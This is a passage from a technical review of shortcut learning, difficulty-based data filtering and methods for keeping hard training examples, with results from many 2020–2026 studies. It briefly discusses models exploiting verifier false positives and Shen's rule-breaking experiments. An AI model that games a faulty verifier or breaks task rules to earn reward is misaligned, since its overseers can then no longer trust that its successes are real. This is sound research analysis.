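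The proof covers a single large gradient step for each of the model's two weight matrices, with an input that already includes the preceding symbol at each position. A standard three-layer transformer with ordinary training behaved similarly, but the change from shortcut to induction head was less sharp.

This result qualifies the conclusion from the fake-news data. When there are no exceptions to the shortcut, the outcome depends on whether one shortcut covers the whole dataset or the model would have to learn many separate ones. A publisher's style is the same across thousands of articles, so adding articles on more topics from the same publisher may not weaken the shortcut much.

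### When fewer exceptions helped

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that more shortcut-conflicting examples are not always better for some small transformers. The models received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to decide whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied *r*, the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer, and tested the models on 2,048 examples where it was always wrong. They counted a run as successful if it got all of these right at any check during training. The table gives the percentage of successful runs out of 30. An attention *head* computes one set of attention scores, and a layer can have several heads.

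| Model | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

As expected, the one-layer, one-head model was less likely to learn the sum rule when the shortcut was more reliable. The model could express the rule, since it learned it in a third of the runs with balanced data. But two-layer models learned the rule more often when the shortcut had fewer exceptions.

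Chou and Hoang propose an explanation based on the gradient. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the model learns it quickly, and the loss on the examples that agree with it falls almost to zero. These examples then barely affect the weights, while the exceptions, which the model keeps getting wrong, still produce large gradients. At the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from the agreeing examples in the two-layer, two-head model, and about 9 times as large in the one-layer, one-head model. The one-layer model still relied on the shortcut, whereas they suggest that a two-layer model has room to learn the sum rule alongside it. They note that the evidence is correlational.

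The result doesn't support removing the conflicting examples. About 1,600 of them remained at *r* = 0.9, and on this account they drove the improvement. The successful two-layer models first spent from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs getting almost every agreeing example right and almost every conflicting one wrong. Filtering out the examples the model couldn't solve at that point would have removed nearly all the conflicting ones, and with them the pressure to learn anything better than the shortcut. The filtered set in the photograph example corresponds to an *r* of about 0.994, far above the values that Chou and Hoang tested on this task.

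Shortcut learning also doesn't explain why two-layer models failed at *r* = 0.5, where the largest number gives no information about the answer. The models probably failed to discover the sum rule. In a version of the task with three possible answers and the first number as the shortcut, 93% of runs of the two-layer, two-head model succeeded when the shortcut was right only 15% of the time. None succeeded when it was right a third of the time, which is chance level, and 90% succeeded when it was right half the time. A shortcut that is right either more or less often than chance seems to help these models start learning.

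It is uncertain how far this extends. Imbalance was better than balance on all four main tasks, but depth did not help on all of them. On one task, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%. Success was also sometimes temporary. When Chou and Hoang penalised large weights more strongly, 21 of the 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head model at *r* = 0.9 reached perfect accuracy, but 15 of those later returned to the shortcut.

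### Two questions about each example

Whether to keep an example depends on whether the model can fit it using the intended rule and whether the shortcut fails on it.

| | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model can fit it by the intended rule | Keep: it teaches the intended rule but doesn't penalise the shortcut | Keep: it penalises the shortcut and the intended rule can replace it |
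| Model cannot fit it by the intended rule | Remove: only the shortcut can lower its loss | Check the label, then decide: it penalises the shortcut but may encourage memorisation |

An ordinary difficulty score doesn't answer either question directly, because it measures whether a model gets the example right by any means. When a shortcut dominates the data, a low difficulty score mostly indicates that the shortcut works, as Fazla and Hashemi argue. The score is a better guide to how hard the intended rule is to apply when the shortcut is rare, as with the glasses. A designer who doesn't know about the shortcut can't tell which of these the score reflects.

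A designer who has some idea what the shortcut is can measure the shortcut and the intended rule separately. Running a model on only the suspected cue, such as the background or a news article's subject label, identifies the examples on which the shortcut fails. Testing a model on examples with the cue removed estimates what it can do by the intended rule. Mulchandani and Kim's difficulty scores for CIFAR-10 were of this kind, because they calculated them before adding the line to the images.

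With their pair of models, Fazla and Hashemi don't need to name the shortcut, but they assume that the model learns it first. Mulchandani and Kim found that this assumption can fail. In their face data, a model's early errors did not distinguish faces with glasses from those without, even when half of the men wore glasses.

In the photograph example, suppose the designers hide the backgrounds and find that the model recognises 80% of the animals in both groups. Keeping only those photographs would leave 760 agreeing and 40 conflicting ones, so the conflicting share would stay at 5%. If they also kept the other 10 conflicting photographs after checking the labels, the share would rise to 6.2%. But 80% may be an underestimate, because hiding the background changes the picture in other ways. Classifiers lost some accuracy on plain backgrounds in Bersch and colleagues' tests, so a filter based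 on such pictures may discard some animals the model can recognise in an ordinary photograph.

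## What capability is lost when hard examples are removed?

A model trained only on examples it can already solve gets no practice past its current limit and never learns the facts in the removed examples. It may also do worse on rare cases, which tend to look hard, and its training signal shrinks as it masters the remaining problems. The size of these losses depends heavily on the filter's definition of "hard". In reinforcement learning, removing problems that a model occasionally solves seems to reduce capability much more than removing those it never solves.

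### How much a filter can remove

*GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights, on about 900,000 competition mathematics problems. The model failed 52% of them, so a filter that kept only the problems it solved would discard roughly 470,000. The filter would discard more for a weaker model.

Stronger models leave fewer problems unsolved. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 3.3 million cleaned mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, answering without a long chain of thought, failed all four attempts at 815,300 of them. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then solved 459,600 of these at least once in five attempts. Neither model solved the remaining problems, which make up about 44% of the hard problems and 11% of the cleaned collection. Some of these may be ambiguous or impossible.

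The gap between models can be just as large in programming. To look for faulty tasks, *X-Coder* (2026) measured how often several models passed every test for a computer-generated task in a single try. The reasoning model R1-0528 did so on 24% of tasks, and GPT-5 at high effort did so on 67%. Removing the tasks each model failed would therefore remove 76% of them for R1-0528 and 33% for GPT-5.

Some of this difficulty comes from faulty tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 20.7% of groups of attempts at software tasks earned no reward, and that 68.8% of those groups were on tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. When the researchers switched off faulty conditions and reran the failed attempts on such tasks, 19.5% passed. They call this a lower bound because they had to leave nearly half of the faulty conditions on. Looser tests may also accept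 some wrong solutions, but many of these tasks evidently need better tests rather than a more capable model.

Discarding every task with unreliable tests can remove hard examples, even if the filter is meant only to improve quality. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) warns that the remaining problems may be mostly easy ones, with few solutions near the boundary between right and wrong.

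### Lost practice and lost knowledge

Ye and colleagues' one-layer graph models did worse when their training graphs had a diameter of at most 2, one link below the models' limit. With language models, designers can also set the cutoff too low without noticing, because they estimate the limit from only a few attempts at each problem.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined the mathematics problems that Chen and colleagues had called "unlearnable". They trained the smallest of the original models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five times. The average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps on the supposedly unlearnable problems and by 0.112 on the learnable ones, so the model was learning the first group at a little over a third of the speed of the second.

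Chen and colleagues' procedure also excludes any hard problem on which the model earns no reward in at least one training run. This excluded 218 problems in the new experiment, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when Chakma and colleagues gave it 128 attempts at each. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, but the result is a reason not to assume that a problem is impossible just because the model never solved it in a training run.

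Which problems counted as hard depended partly on chance. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of hard problems as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. A filter based on 16 attempts therefore removes a somewhat different set of problems each time it runs. Their training runs allowed much shorter answers than the original runs did, so the learning speeds may not carry over exactly.

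Permanently removing hard examples also gives up whatever the model could have learned from them later with help. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), which rewrites hard problems in easier forms, reports that up to 18.9% of them became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

Problems that a small model fails can be useful for training immediately if someone supplies the solutions. Gao and colleagues built a training set from the 459,600 problems that Qwen3-8B failed four times and a larger model solved, with worked solutions from a third model. A strict filter based on Qwen3-8B's answers would have removed all of these problems. Fine-tuning on this set raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on nine mathematics tests from 26.2 to 64.1, a larger gain than from any other public dataset in their comparison. The datasets differ in their sources and in the models that wrote the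 solutions, so difficulty may not explain the advantage.

The loss of knowledge is easier to predict than the loss of skills. A model may learn to do long calculations by practising shorter ones, but it can't infer one town's location from another's. If designers remove facts the model doesn't know from the fine-tuning data, they have to find another way to supply the ones it needs.

### Rare cases

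Many datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model must memorise some of the rare ones to reach the best possible accuracy. If a kind of example appears only once in the training data and its label can't be inferred from the other kinds, the model can get similar test cases right only by fitting that single example, or by luck. One such kind barely affects accuracy, but thousands together can make up a noticeable share of the test cases.

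A simplified version of Feldman's bound is:

extra test error ≥ τ · (number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

Let τ be the average share of test cases that belong to any one kind seen once in training. In long-tailed data with *n* training examples, τ is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. If 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are the only ones of their kind and τ is 1/20,000, a model that gets all 2,000 wrong loses at least 2,000/20,000, or 10 percentage points, of test accuracy relative to the best possible learning method.

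Removing examples that are the only ones of their kind has much the same effect as failing to fit them. A filter based on a model's errors is likely to remove them, because the model can't predict the label for a kind of example it hasn't seen. The filter also removes mislabelled examples, whose labels are equally hard to predict, so some removals may do no harm.

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They estimated how much more often networks classified each image correctly when it was in the training set than when it was not. A large difference means the networks had to memorise the image. Removing the most strongly memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of images at random.

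Average accuracy can hide how unevenly this loss is spread across groups. Suppose 500 of 10,000 medical images show a rare condition, and a model misclassifies 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Keeping only the images it classifies correctly removes 200 images of the rare condition and 475 others, so the rare condition's share falls from 5% to 3.2%. If accuracy on that condition then drops by 10 points, overall accuracy on data with the original mix drops by only half a point. A designer would have to measure accuracy for each group separately to notice. Examples that contradict a shortcut are often rare too, so the same filter may both reduce accuracy on a small group and strengthen the shortcut.

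### Data pruning when examples are scarce or plentiful

*Data pruning* means shrinking a training set without losing much accuracy, usually to save computation. Test error tends to fall slowly as data are added, roughly in proportion to N^(−a) for N examples. If *a* is 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data, so most of the added examples reduce the error very little.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues analyse which training examples to keep for a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The classifier learns from labels supplied by another classifier of the same form, and an example is hard if it lies close to the boundary. Keeping the hard examples works better when there are many examples for each adjustable weight, because the easy ones are then redundant. When there are few, keeping the easy examples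 works better, because they show roughly where the boundary runs. Experiments with image classifiers showed a similar switch.

In the theory, the learner has the same form as the classifier that supplied the labels, so even the hard examples are within its expressive capacity. The theory therefore does not contradict the case for removing examples beyond a model's capacity, but it implies that a designer with plenty of data should be reluctant to discard examples that are difficult but solvable. It also gives no guarantee for small groups. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning worsened the imbalance between image classes, and they had to rebalance the classes partly to compensate.

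Later experiments on language models don't neatly follow the rule that easy examples are more useful when data is scarce. In some of them, a dozen hard problems were more useful than a dozen easy ones. A pre-trained model has already learned a great deal, so it may behave like a learner with plenty of data even when the new training set is tiny.

### Easy data against hard data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples provide most of the benefit of hard ones. They trained or prompted models with either kind and tested them on hard questions. Their main measure is

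share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each word stands for accuracy on the hard questions after that kind of training. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the share is 80%. With Llama-2-70B and examples placed in the prompt, it was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of hardness. It fell when the gap in difficulty was very large. On college science questions, the share was 74% with examples from eighth-grade tests and 57% with examples from third-grade tests.

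Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the model's own success rate, then trained the model with GRPO on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the improvement in percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Tenth used for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
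|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Hardest | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |
| Random | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave the best results for every model, but training on a random tenth scored only 1 to 5 points lower. The easiest tenth did much worse except with Llama, which was the weakest model before training. Llama gained 36.5 points from the easy problems, which suggests that much of the improvement came from something models could learn from any of the problems, such as the expected answer format.

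Training on the hardest tenth of the examples also gave the best results on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects, with only about 12 training problems. Pikus and colleagues report better results on harder problems outside the training distribution too, but that evidence is very weak. The test had 15 questions, and the model trained on hard problems scored 40.0% while the untrained one scored 33.3%, a difference of one question.

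The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use different definitions and tests. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, make a useful third comparison. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models, assuming that

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 gets the question right 88% of the time, and one that falls short by 2 gets it right 12% of the time.

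| Study | What "hard" means | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures, such as school grade or number of reasoning steps | 8–10 examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on 160 | Hard questions |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model itself rarely succeeds before training | GRPO on a tenth of the problems | Problems of all difficulties |
| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of other models rarely succeed | Fine-tuning on one tenth of a benchmark | Each of the other nine tenths |

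Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty barely match difficulty for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, and some correlations were negative. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues called easy may therefore have been hard for the models, and vice versa, which would make the effects of training on easy and hard data look more similar.

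When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one level of difficulty at a time, the models improved most on questions of similar difficulty. On questions much easier or harder than the training examples, they sometimes did worse than before training. On this evidence, removing hard examples lowers accuracy on hard questions, though training only on hard examples doesn't protect accuracy on easy ones either. But the training sets were small, with about 130 problems for each level of GSM8K, and Kordi and colleagues did not test mixtures of levels.

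The capability lost also depends on the training method. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge that a model gained in pre-training. If so, the examples don't need to contain that knowledge, and easy ones can work nearly as well as hard ones. GRPO, however, learns only from problems where some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail. When Pikus and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the hardest tenth of problems produced such mixed results in 34.1% of training steps, compared with 3.7% for the easiest tenth. The "hard" problems that helped were therefore often ones the model could sometimes solve, and a filter that removes only problems the model never solves would keep them.

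Other reinforcement-learning results fit this distinction only in part. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on the two hardest of five levels did better at every level than those trained on easier ones. But the researchers chose each model's best version by its score on a balanced test set, which may have inflated the results. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), training a model to find objects in images using only examples it had failed lowered its precision from 61.7% to 60.8%, while training on a random selection reached 64.5%.

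*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compares training sets for *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model corrects a student model's answers as the student writes them. Students trained on only very hard or only very easy mathematics problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture. To limit the loss of capability, a designer should therefore keep solvable problems of widely varying difficulty, including some near the model's limit.

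### A shrinking signal

A fixed set of solvable problems becomes less useful as the model improves. Once the model solves a problem 99% of the time, every attempt succeeds in 85% of groups of 16 attempts, and those groups contribute nothing to training under GRPO. Removing the hard problems makes this happen sooner, because the model would have kept making mistakes on them.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. It solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times, so it had almost mastered 61% of the set. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all 7,500 problems raised its average score on five mathematics tests by only 0.3 percentage points, from 40.6% to 40.9%.

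Their remedy uses the model's rare mistakes on the 2,147 nearly solved problems:

1. Take one wrong attempt at a problem.
2. Cut it off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. Have the model continue from each point several times.
4. Keep the beginning from which it reaches the right answer closest to half the time.
5. Train the model to finish the problem from there.

A problem that the model solves 95% of the time then becomes one it solves about half the time. The average score rose to 44.5%, slightly above the 44.0% from training on the same number of new, moderately difficult problems. Cutting every wrong attempt halfway through took less computation and worked almost as well (44.3%). When Kim and colleagues collected new mistakes from the improved model and trained it again, the average reached 45.0%.

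The model also became better at recovering from errors. When it continued from the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But it benefited less from the first 30% of a correct solution, which raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model on mathematics, and their method can't use problems on which the model never fails. The method recovers some of the lost signal, but it doesn't teach the facts or rare cases that a filter has removed.

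Another risk, according to Washbourne and colleagues, is that errors in the verifier or accidental patterns in the answers can dominate the remaining training signal on nearly solved problems. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers. The share of rejected answers that are actually correct is then about 1% if the model is right half the time, but two thirds if it is right 99.5% of the time. Training then mostly favours whatever the verifier happens to accept, such as one way of writing a fraction. A restriction meant to prevent shortcuts could therefore encourage small new ones if training on the same problems goes on for too long.

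### Measuring shortcuts and capability together

Hase, Pikus, Kordi and their colleagues judge models by whether the answers are right, so a correct answer reached by a shortcut counts as capability. Suppose a model solves 30% of hard test problems properly and gets another 15% right with a shortcut. When trained without examples beyond its capacity, it still solves 30% properly but gets only 3% right with the shortcut. Its score falls from 45% to 33%, although it has lost none of the ability its designers wanted.

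Shen's experiments on rule-breaking come closer to measuring both, since they record rule violations and legitimate successes in the same attempts. But they vary the rewards rather than the difficulty of the tasks, and they don't test general capability. Ye and colleagues removed graphs beyond the model's capacity and tested for the shortcut, but their models only solve connectivity problems. To separate the two effects in a language model, researchers would have to train it with and without the hard examples, then test both versions on ordinary problems, on altered problems where the shortcut fails, and on unrelated tasks.

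## Can harder examples be brought within a model's capacity?

A designer who wants to keep hard examples can give the model more computation, let it work up to them gradually, or supply part of the solution during training. Each approach has raised accuracy on problems that models rarely or never solved before. But only one of the studies described here directly measured whether the model used a shortcut, and in another, the model may have used the help itself as a shortcut.

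### More layers

For graph connectivity, the 3^L limit gives the number of layers a model needs:

L = log₃(diameter), rounded up

A model needs three layers for graphs of diameter 27, four for diameter 81, and only seven for diameter 1,000. In a related result, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can solve graph connectivity if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

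Adding a layer expands the model's expressive capacity to cover many graphs that were previously beyond it, so the designer doesn't have to discard them. But training may still not find the right weights. Ye and colleagues' standard transformer kept failing on the two-chain graphs even when they added layers.

Adding a layer also changes which training examples are at capacity. For a three-layer model, these are graphs with a diameter of 27, so the designer would need graphs with at least 28 nodes to include any.

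### Longer reasoning

A language model can also do more computation with the same number of layers by writing out intermediate steps. Producing each token takes one pass through all the layers, and the token then joins the input, so the next pass can build on it. A model that follows an unbranched path one link at a time would need about 81 passes to cover 81 links, whereas a four-layer connectivity model could cover them in one. Writing out steps is slower than using more layers, but the number of steps can grow with the size of the problem.

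In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether longer reasoning during training also changes which rule a model learns. They treat reasoning as the repeated application of one function and reward only the final answer during training. In simplified settings, they prove that more repetitions can improve out-of-distribution performance even after in-distribution performance stops improving.

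One reason is that repetition can rule out wrong functions. Suppose the intended rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 0, but the training data cover only 0 and 1. A model that applies a function once can fit the data and still send 2 to any number. If the model must apply the same function twice, only one function on these three numbers fits the data, the one that sends 0 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to 0. Applying it twice to 2 gives the correct answer, 0. For a cycle of 2,311 numbers, a theorem by Xue and colleagues implies that at least three quarters of all sufficiently large repetition counts leave only the correct rule.

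Their other theorem covers cases where a shortcut remains possible. The model's output is the sum of a structured part, which improves with repetition, and a shortcut part, which need not. The theorem gives separate bounds on the two kinds of error:

in-distribution error ≤ δ

C₁ · ε ≤ OOD error ≤ C₂ · (ε + ρ)

δ measures how well the shortcut alone can fit the training data, including any penalty that training places on it. ε is the structured part's lowest possible training error, and ρ limits the penalty on that part. C₁ and C₂ are constants. In one example, the structured part has to multiply a number by 2, but each repetition can multiply it by at most 1.1. Seven repetitions can therefore multiply it by at most 1.95, and eight by at most 2.14. The in-distribution error is below 0.006 for any number of repetitions, but the OOD error is at least 0.81 with one repetition and at most 0.056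 with eight or more.

The second theorem assumes that training penalises the shortcut enough without penalising the structured part too much. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning may not help against a natural-looking shortcut that training doesn't strongly discourage.

They also report two experiments. In the first, a looped transformer had to make four jumps back through a sequence of symbols. Its in-distribution accuracy was close to 100% with about two loops, but its OOD accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops. In the second, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on polynomial equations, with different limits on how many tokens it could write. In-distribution accuracy peaked at a limit of 256 tokens, but OOD accuracy, measured on arithmetic expressions, kept rising with higher limits. The trend held when every model could write up to 4,096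 tokens in the test.

With limits of 128 or 256 tokens, the model earned almost no reward at first. The reward began to rise when its responses suddenly became shorter, and it eventually gave answers with little intermediate reasoning. The short limit may have put the step-by-step solution beyond the model's capacity, so that training favoured another rule. This would fit Ye and colleagues' explanation of shortcuts, but Xue and colleagues measured accuracy and only inferred that the model used a less general method. A model trained to give very short answers might also do worse at arithmetic without having learned any shortcut for polynomials.

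### Separate contexts for subproblems

Written reasoning gives a model more computation, but it also adds text that can contain misleading cues. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare a model that has all its previous steps in context with a *recursive* model, which has only the current subproblem. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10, the recursive model opens a new context for the square, and from there another for double(2). The innermost context returns 4, the next returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the outermost gives the final answer, 7. Each context passes back only its answer, so the model can also handle calculations whose full text would be too long for a single context.

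Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. They prove that a transformer with access to the full text can represent the recursive model's rule with little added length, so recursion should offer only a small advantage on data from the training distribution.

The extra text can do harm out of distribution. Suppose the learner finds a rule that uses the full text, fits the training data, and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that this rule must fail on some subproblem when it appears alone, even though the rule got it right in training. Otherwise, the rule would also work on the subproblems alone, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than every rule that does. Real training doesn't simply choose the shortest rule, so a particular transformer may not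 learn a rule like this.

They trained six-layer transformers on such expressions, using calculations of up to 595 tokens. Both models correctly solved at least 99.6% of new calculations within that length. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the full-text model 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. The recursive model's score fell at that length partly because some individual subproblems were also longer than any in training.

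Yang and colleagues then tested for shortcuts directly by building six datasets in which a cue in the full text always agreed with the answer during training but not in the OOD test. The recursive model did not have access to the cue. The table gives percentages on the OOD test.

| Cue planted in the full text | Recursive model correct | Full-text model correct | Full-text answers that match the cue |
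|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| A hidden intermediate value | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| A combination of distant values | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| A combination of values near the answer | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| A combination weighted by position | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Whether the answer is at an odd or even position | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

This is strong evidence that the full-text model used the planted shortcuts. It had scored at least 99.7% on in-distribution tests of all six datasets and could have represented the recursive rule, so a lack of capacity was not why it used them. As with Verma's news articles, the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut.

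The test is less informative about the recursive model because Yang and colleagues put every cue outside the text that model received. A cue inside a subproblem could still mislead the model. Using separate contexts also requires training data that marks where each subproblem begins and ends. A program can add these marks for arithmetic, but most ordinary text lacks them.

### Raising difficulty in steps

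Another option is to leave the architecture alone and let the model produce its own training examples at gradually increasing difficulty. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, use the following loop:

1. Train the model on problems with correct answers, up to a chosen difficulty.
2. Give it slightly harder problems and record its answers.
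3. Discard answers that look unreliable, if the task needs a filter.
4. Train the model further on the old and new examples, drawing half of them from the newest set.
5. Repeat with harder problems.

The loop relies on models being able to solve problems slightly harder than those they trained on, as one of the graph-search transformers could.

Lee and colleagues mainly used a six-layer transformer with 14 million weights. For addition with the digits in reverse order, they supplied 2 million correct examples of up to 16 digits. Each later round added 50,000 problems one digit longer, labelled with the model's own answers. The table gives the lengths reached on several tasks.

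| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 symbols | Over 120 symbols | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Length and agreement |
| Finding a path through a maze | 9 steps | About 30 steps | Agreement |

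The length filter removes answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because the models' wrong answers often left out digits or whole steps. The agreement filter uses several models trained from different random starting points and keeps an answer only if enough of them agree on it. When five models multiplied five-digit numbers by six-digit ones, they were right 31% of the time on average. When at least four agreed on an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time.

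Without a filter, errors can build up from round to round. A wrong answer enters the next training set as if it were correct, which lowers accuracy on the next length and adds more wrong answers. If accuracy fell by 1% of its previous value each round, a model that started at 100% would be at 55% after 60 rounds. With a loss of 0.1% per round, it would still be at 94%. The actual decline, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche", can be much faster. In their multiplication experiment, accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven unfiltered rounds.

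To test how much error the loop can tolerate, they added wrong answers to the reversed-addition data after 5 or 20 rounds and continued training for another five rounds. Accuracy collapsed once the share of wrong answers was large enough, although the model tolerated more of them after 20 rounds. Answers with dropped digits or digits off by one did more damage than random numbers of the right length. The models also memorised their mistakes, and their accuracy on problems they had originally answered wrongly fell further as training continued.

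These findings suggest that a shortcut could spread through the loop, because it repeats the same kind of error. The agreement filter wouldn't catch a shortcut that all the models had learned from the same initial data. Lee and colleagues measured exact accuracy on longer problems but didn't test for shortcuts. Their measure would expose a rule that works only at short lengths, but not necessarily other kinds of shortcut.

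Their maze experiments come closest to such a test. They compared two filters. One checked whether every move followed a real link, and the other checked only whether the path ended in the right place. The first was much more effective. The second would accept a path that jumps to the goal through links that don't exist, much as a faulty verifier gives a false-positive reward.

Raising difficulty in steps can increase a model's demonstrated capacity but not its expressive capacity. If Ye and colleagues' two-layer disentangled model labelled graphs with connected nodes ten links apart, it would either miss those pairs or rely on the degree shortcut, and the loop would then train it on those answers. The method also needs a way to rank problems by difficulty and some initial success at the next level. Lee and colleagues report that a model trained on multiplication without written steps solved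 too few problems with larger numbers to start the loop.

### Partial solutions

In reinforcement learning, a designer can make a hard problem easier by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution and asking it to finish. The longer the beginning, the more often the model succeeds. The verifier still checks the final answer. Training updates the weights using only the text the model writes, so the model isn't trained to imitate the part it was given.

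Beliaev adjusts the length during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where attempts at a problem differ most in their rewards. If *q* is the share of the solution given and *p* the resulting success rate, the basic adjustment is

next q = q + (0.5 − p) · (q − previous q) / (p − previous p)

Suppose the model succeeds 62% of the time when given 60% of each solution, and 56% of the time when given 55%. The formula then reduces the share to 50%. Problems that were harder for the model before training get a somewhat larger share. In the last fifth of training, a falling upper limit brings the share to zero for every problem, so the model also practises without help.

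Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on hard mathematics problems. All the methods used the same amount of training computation, and the tests included no partial solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MATH-500 | Other hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 22.8 |
| GRPO | 63.7 | 30.1 |
| GRPO without the never-solved problems | 63.9 | 30.8 |
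| Partial solutions of fixed lengths | 65.4 | 36.2 |
| Partial solutions adjusted, then withdrawn | 70.1 | 48.2 |

In this comparison, making hard problems easier worked better than removing them. Removing the problems the model never solved hardly changed accuracy, while training on them with adjusted help raised accuracy on new hard problems to about 18 points above ordinary GRPO. Withdrawing the help accounts for little of the gain, since a run without the final withdrawal still reached 44.8%. However, the result comes from a single independent author who has not released the training code, and the computation figures exclude the initial measurement of difficulty.

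Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, use a simpler method. They took problems that a model with 4 billion weights had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they found the shortest opening of a reference solution that let the model succeed at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, whose lengths stayed fixed throughout. The table gives unaided success rates in per cent. HMMT is a school mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set.

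| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with and without openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| The same, plus hard problems with openings | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Ordinary GRPO made some progress even on problems the model had failed 128 times, so a filter based on those failures would have removed problems the model could learn. Adding easy problems slowed this progress sharply, because training then mostly improved performance on problems the model could already solve. Giving the model partial solutions largely prevented the slowdown. The scores on the hard problems may partly reflect memorisation, since the model trained on those problems, but its HMMT scores improved too.

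Training the model to imitate the full human solutions was much worse. Its single-attempt success rate on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. A correct solution can apparently be a useful starting point even when it is a poor text to imitate.

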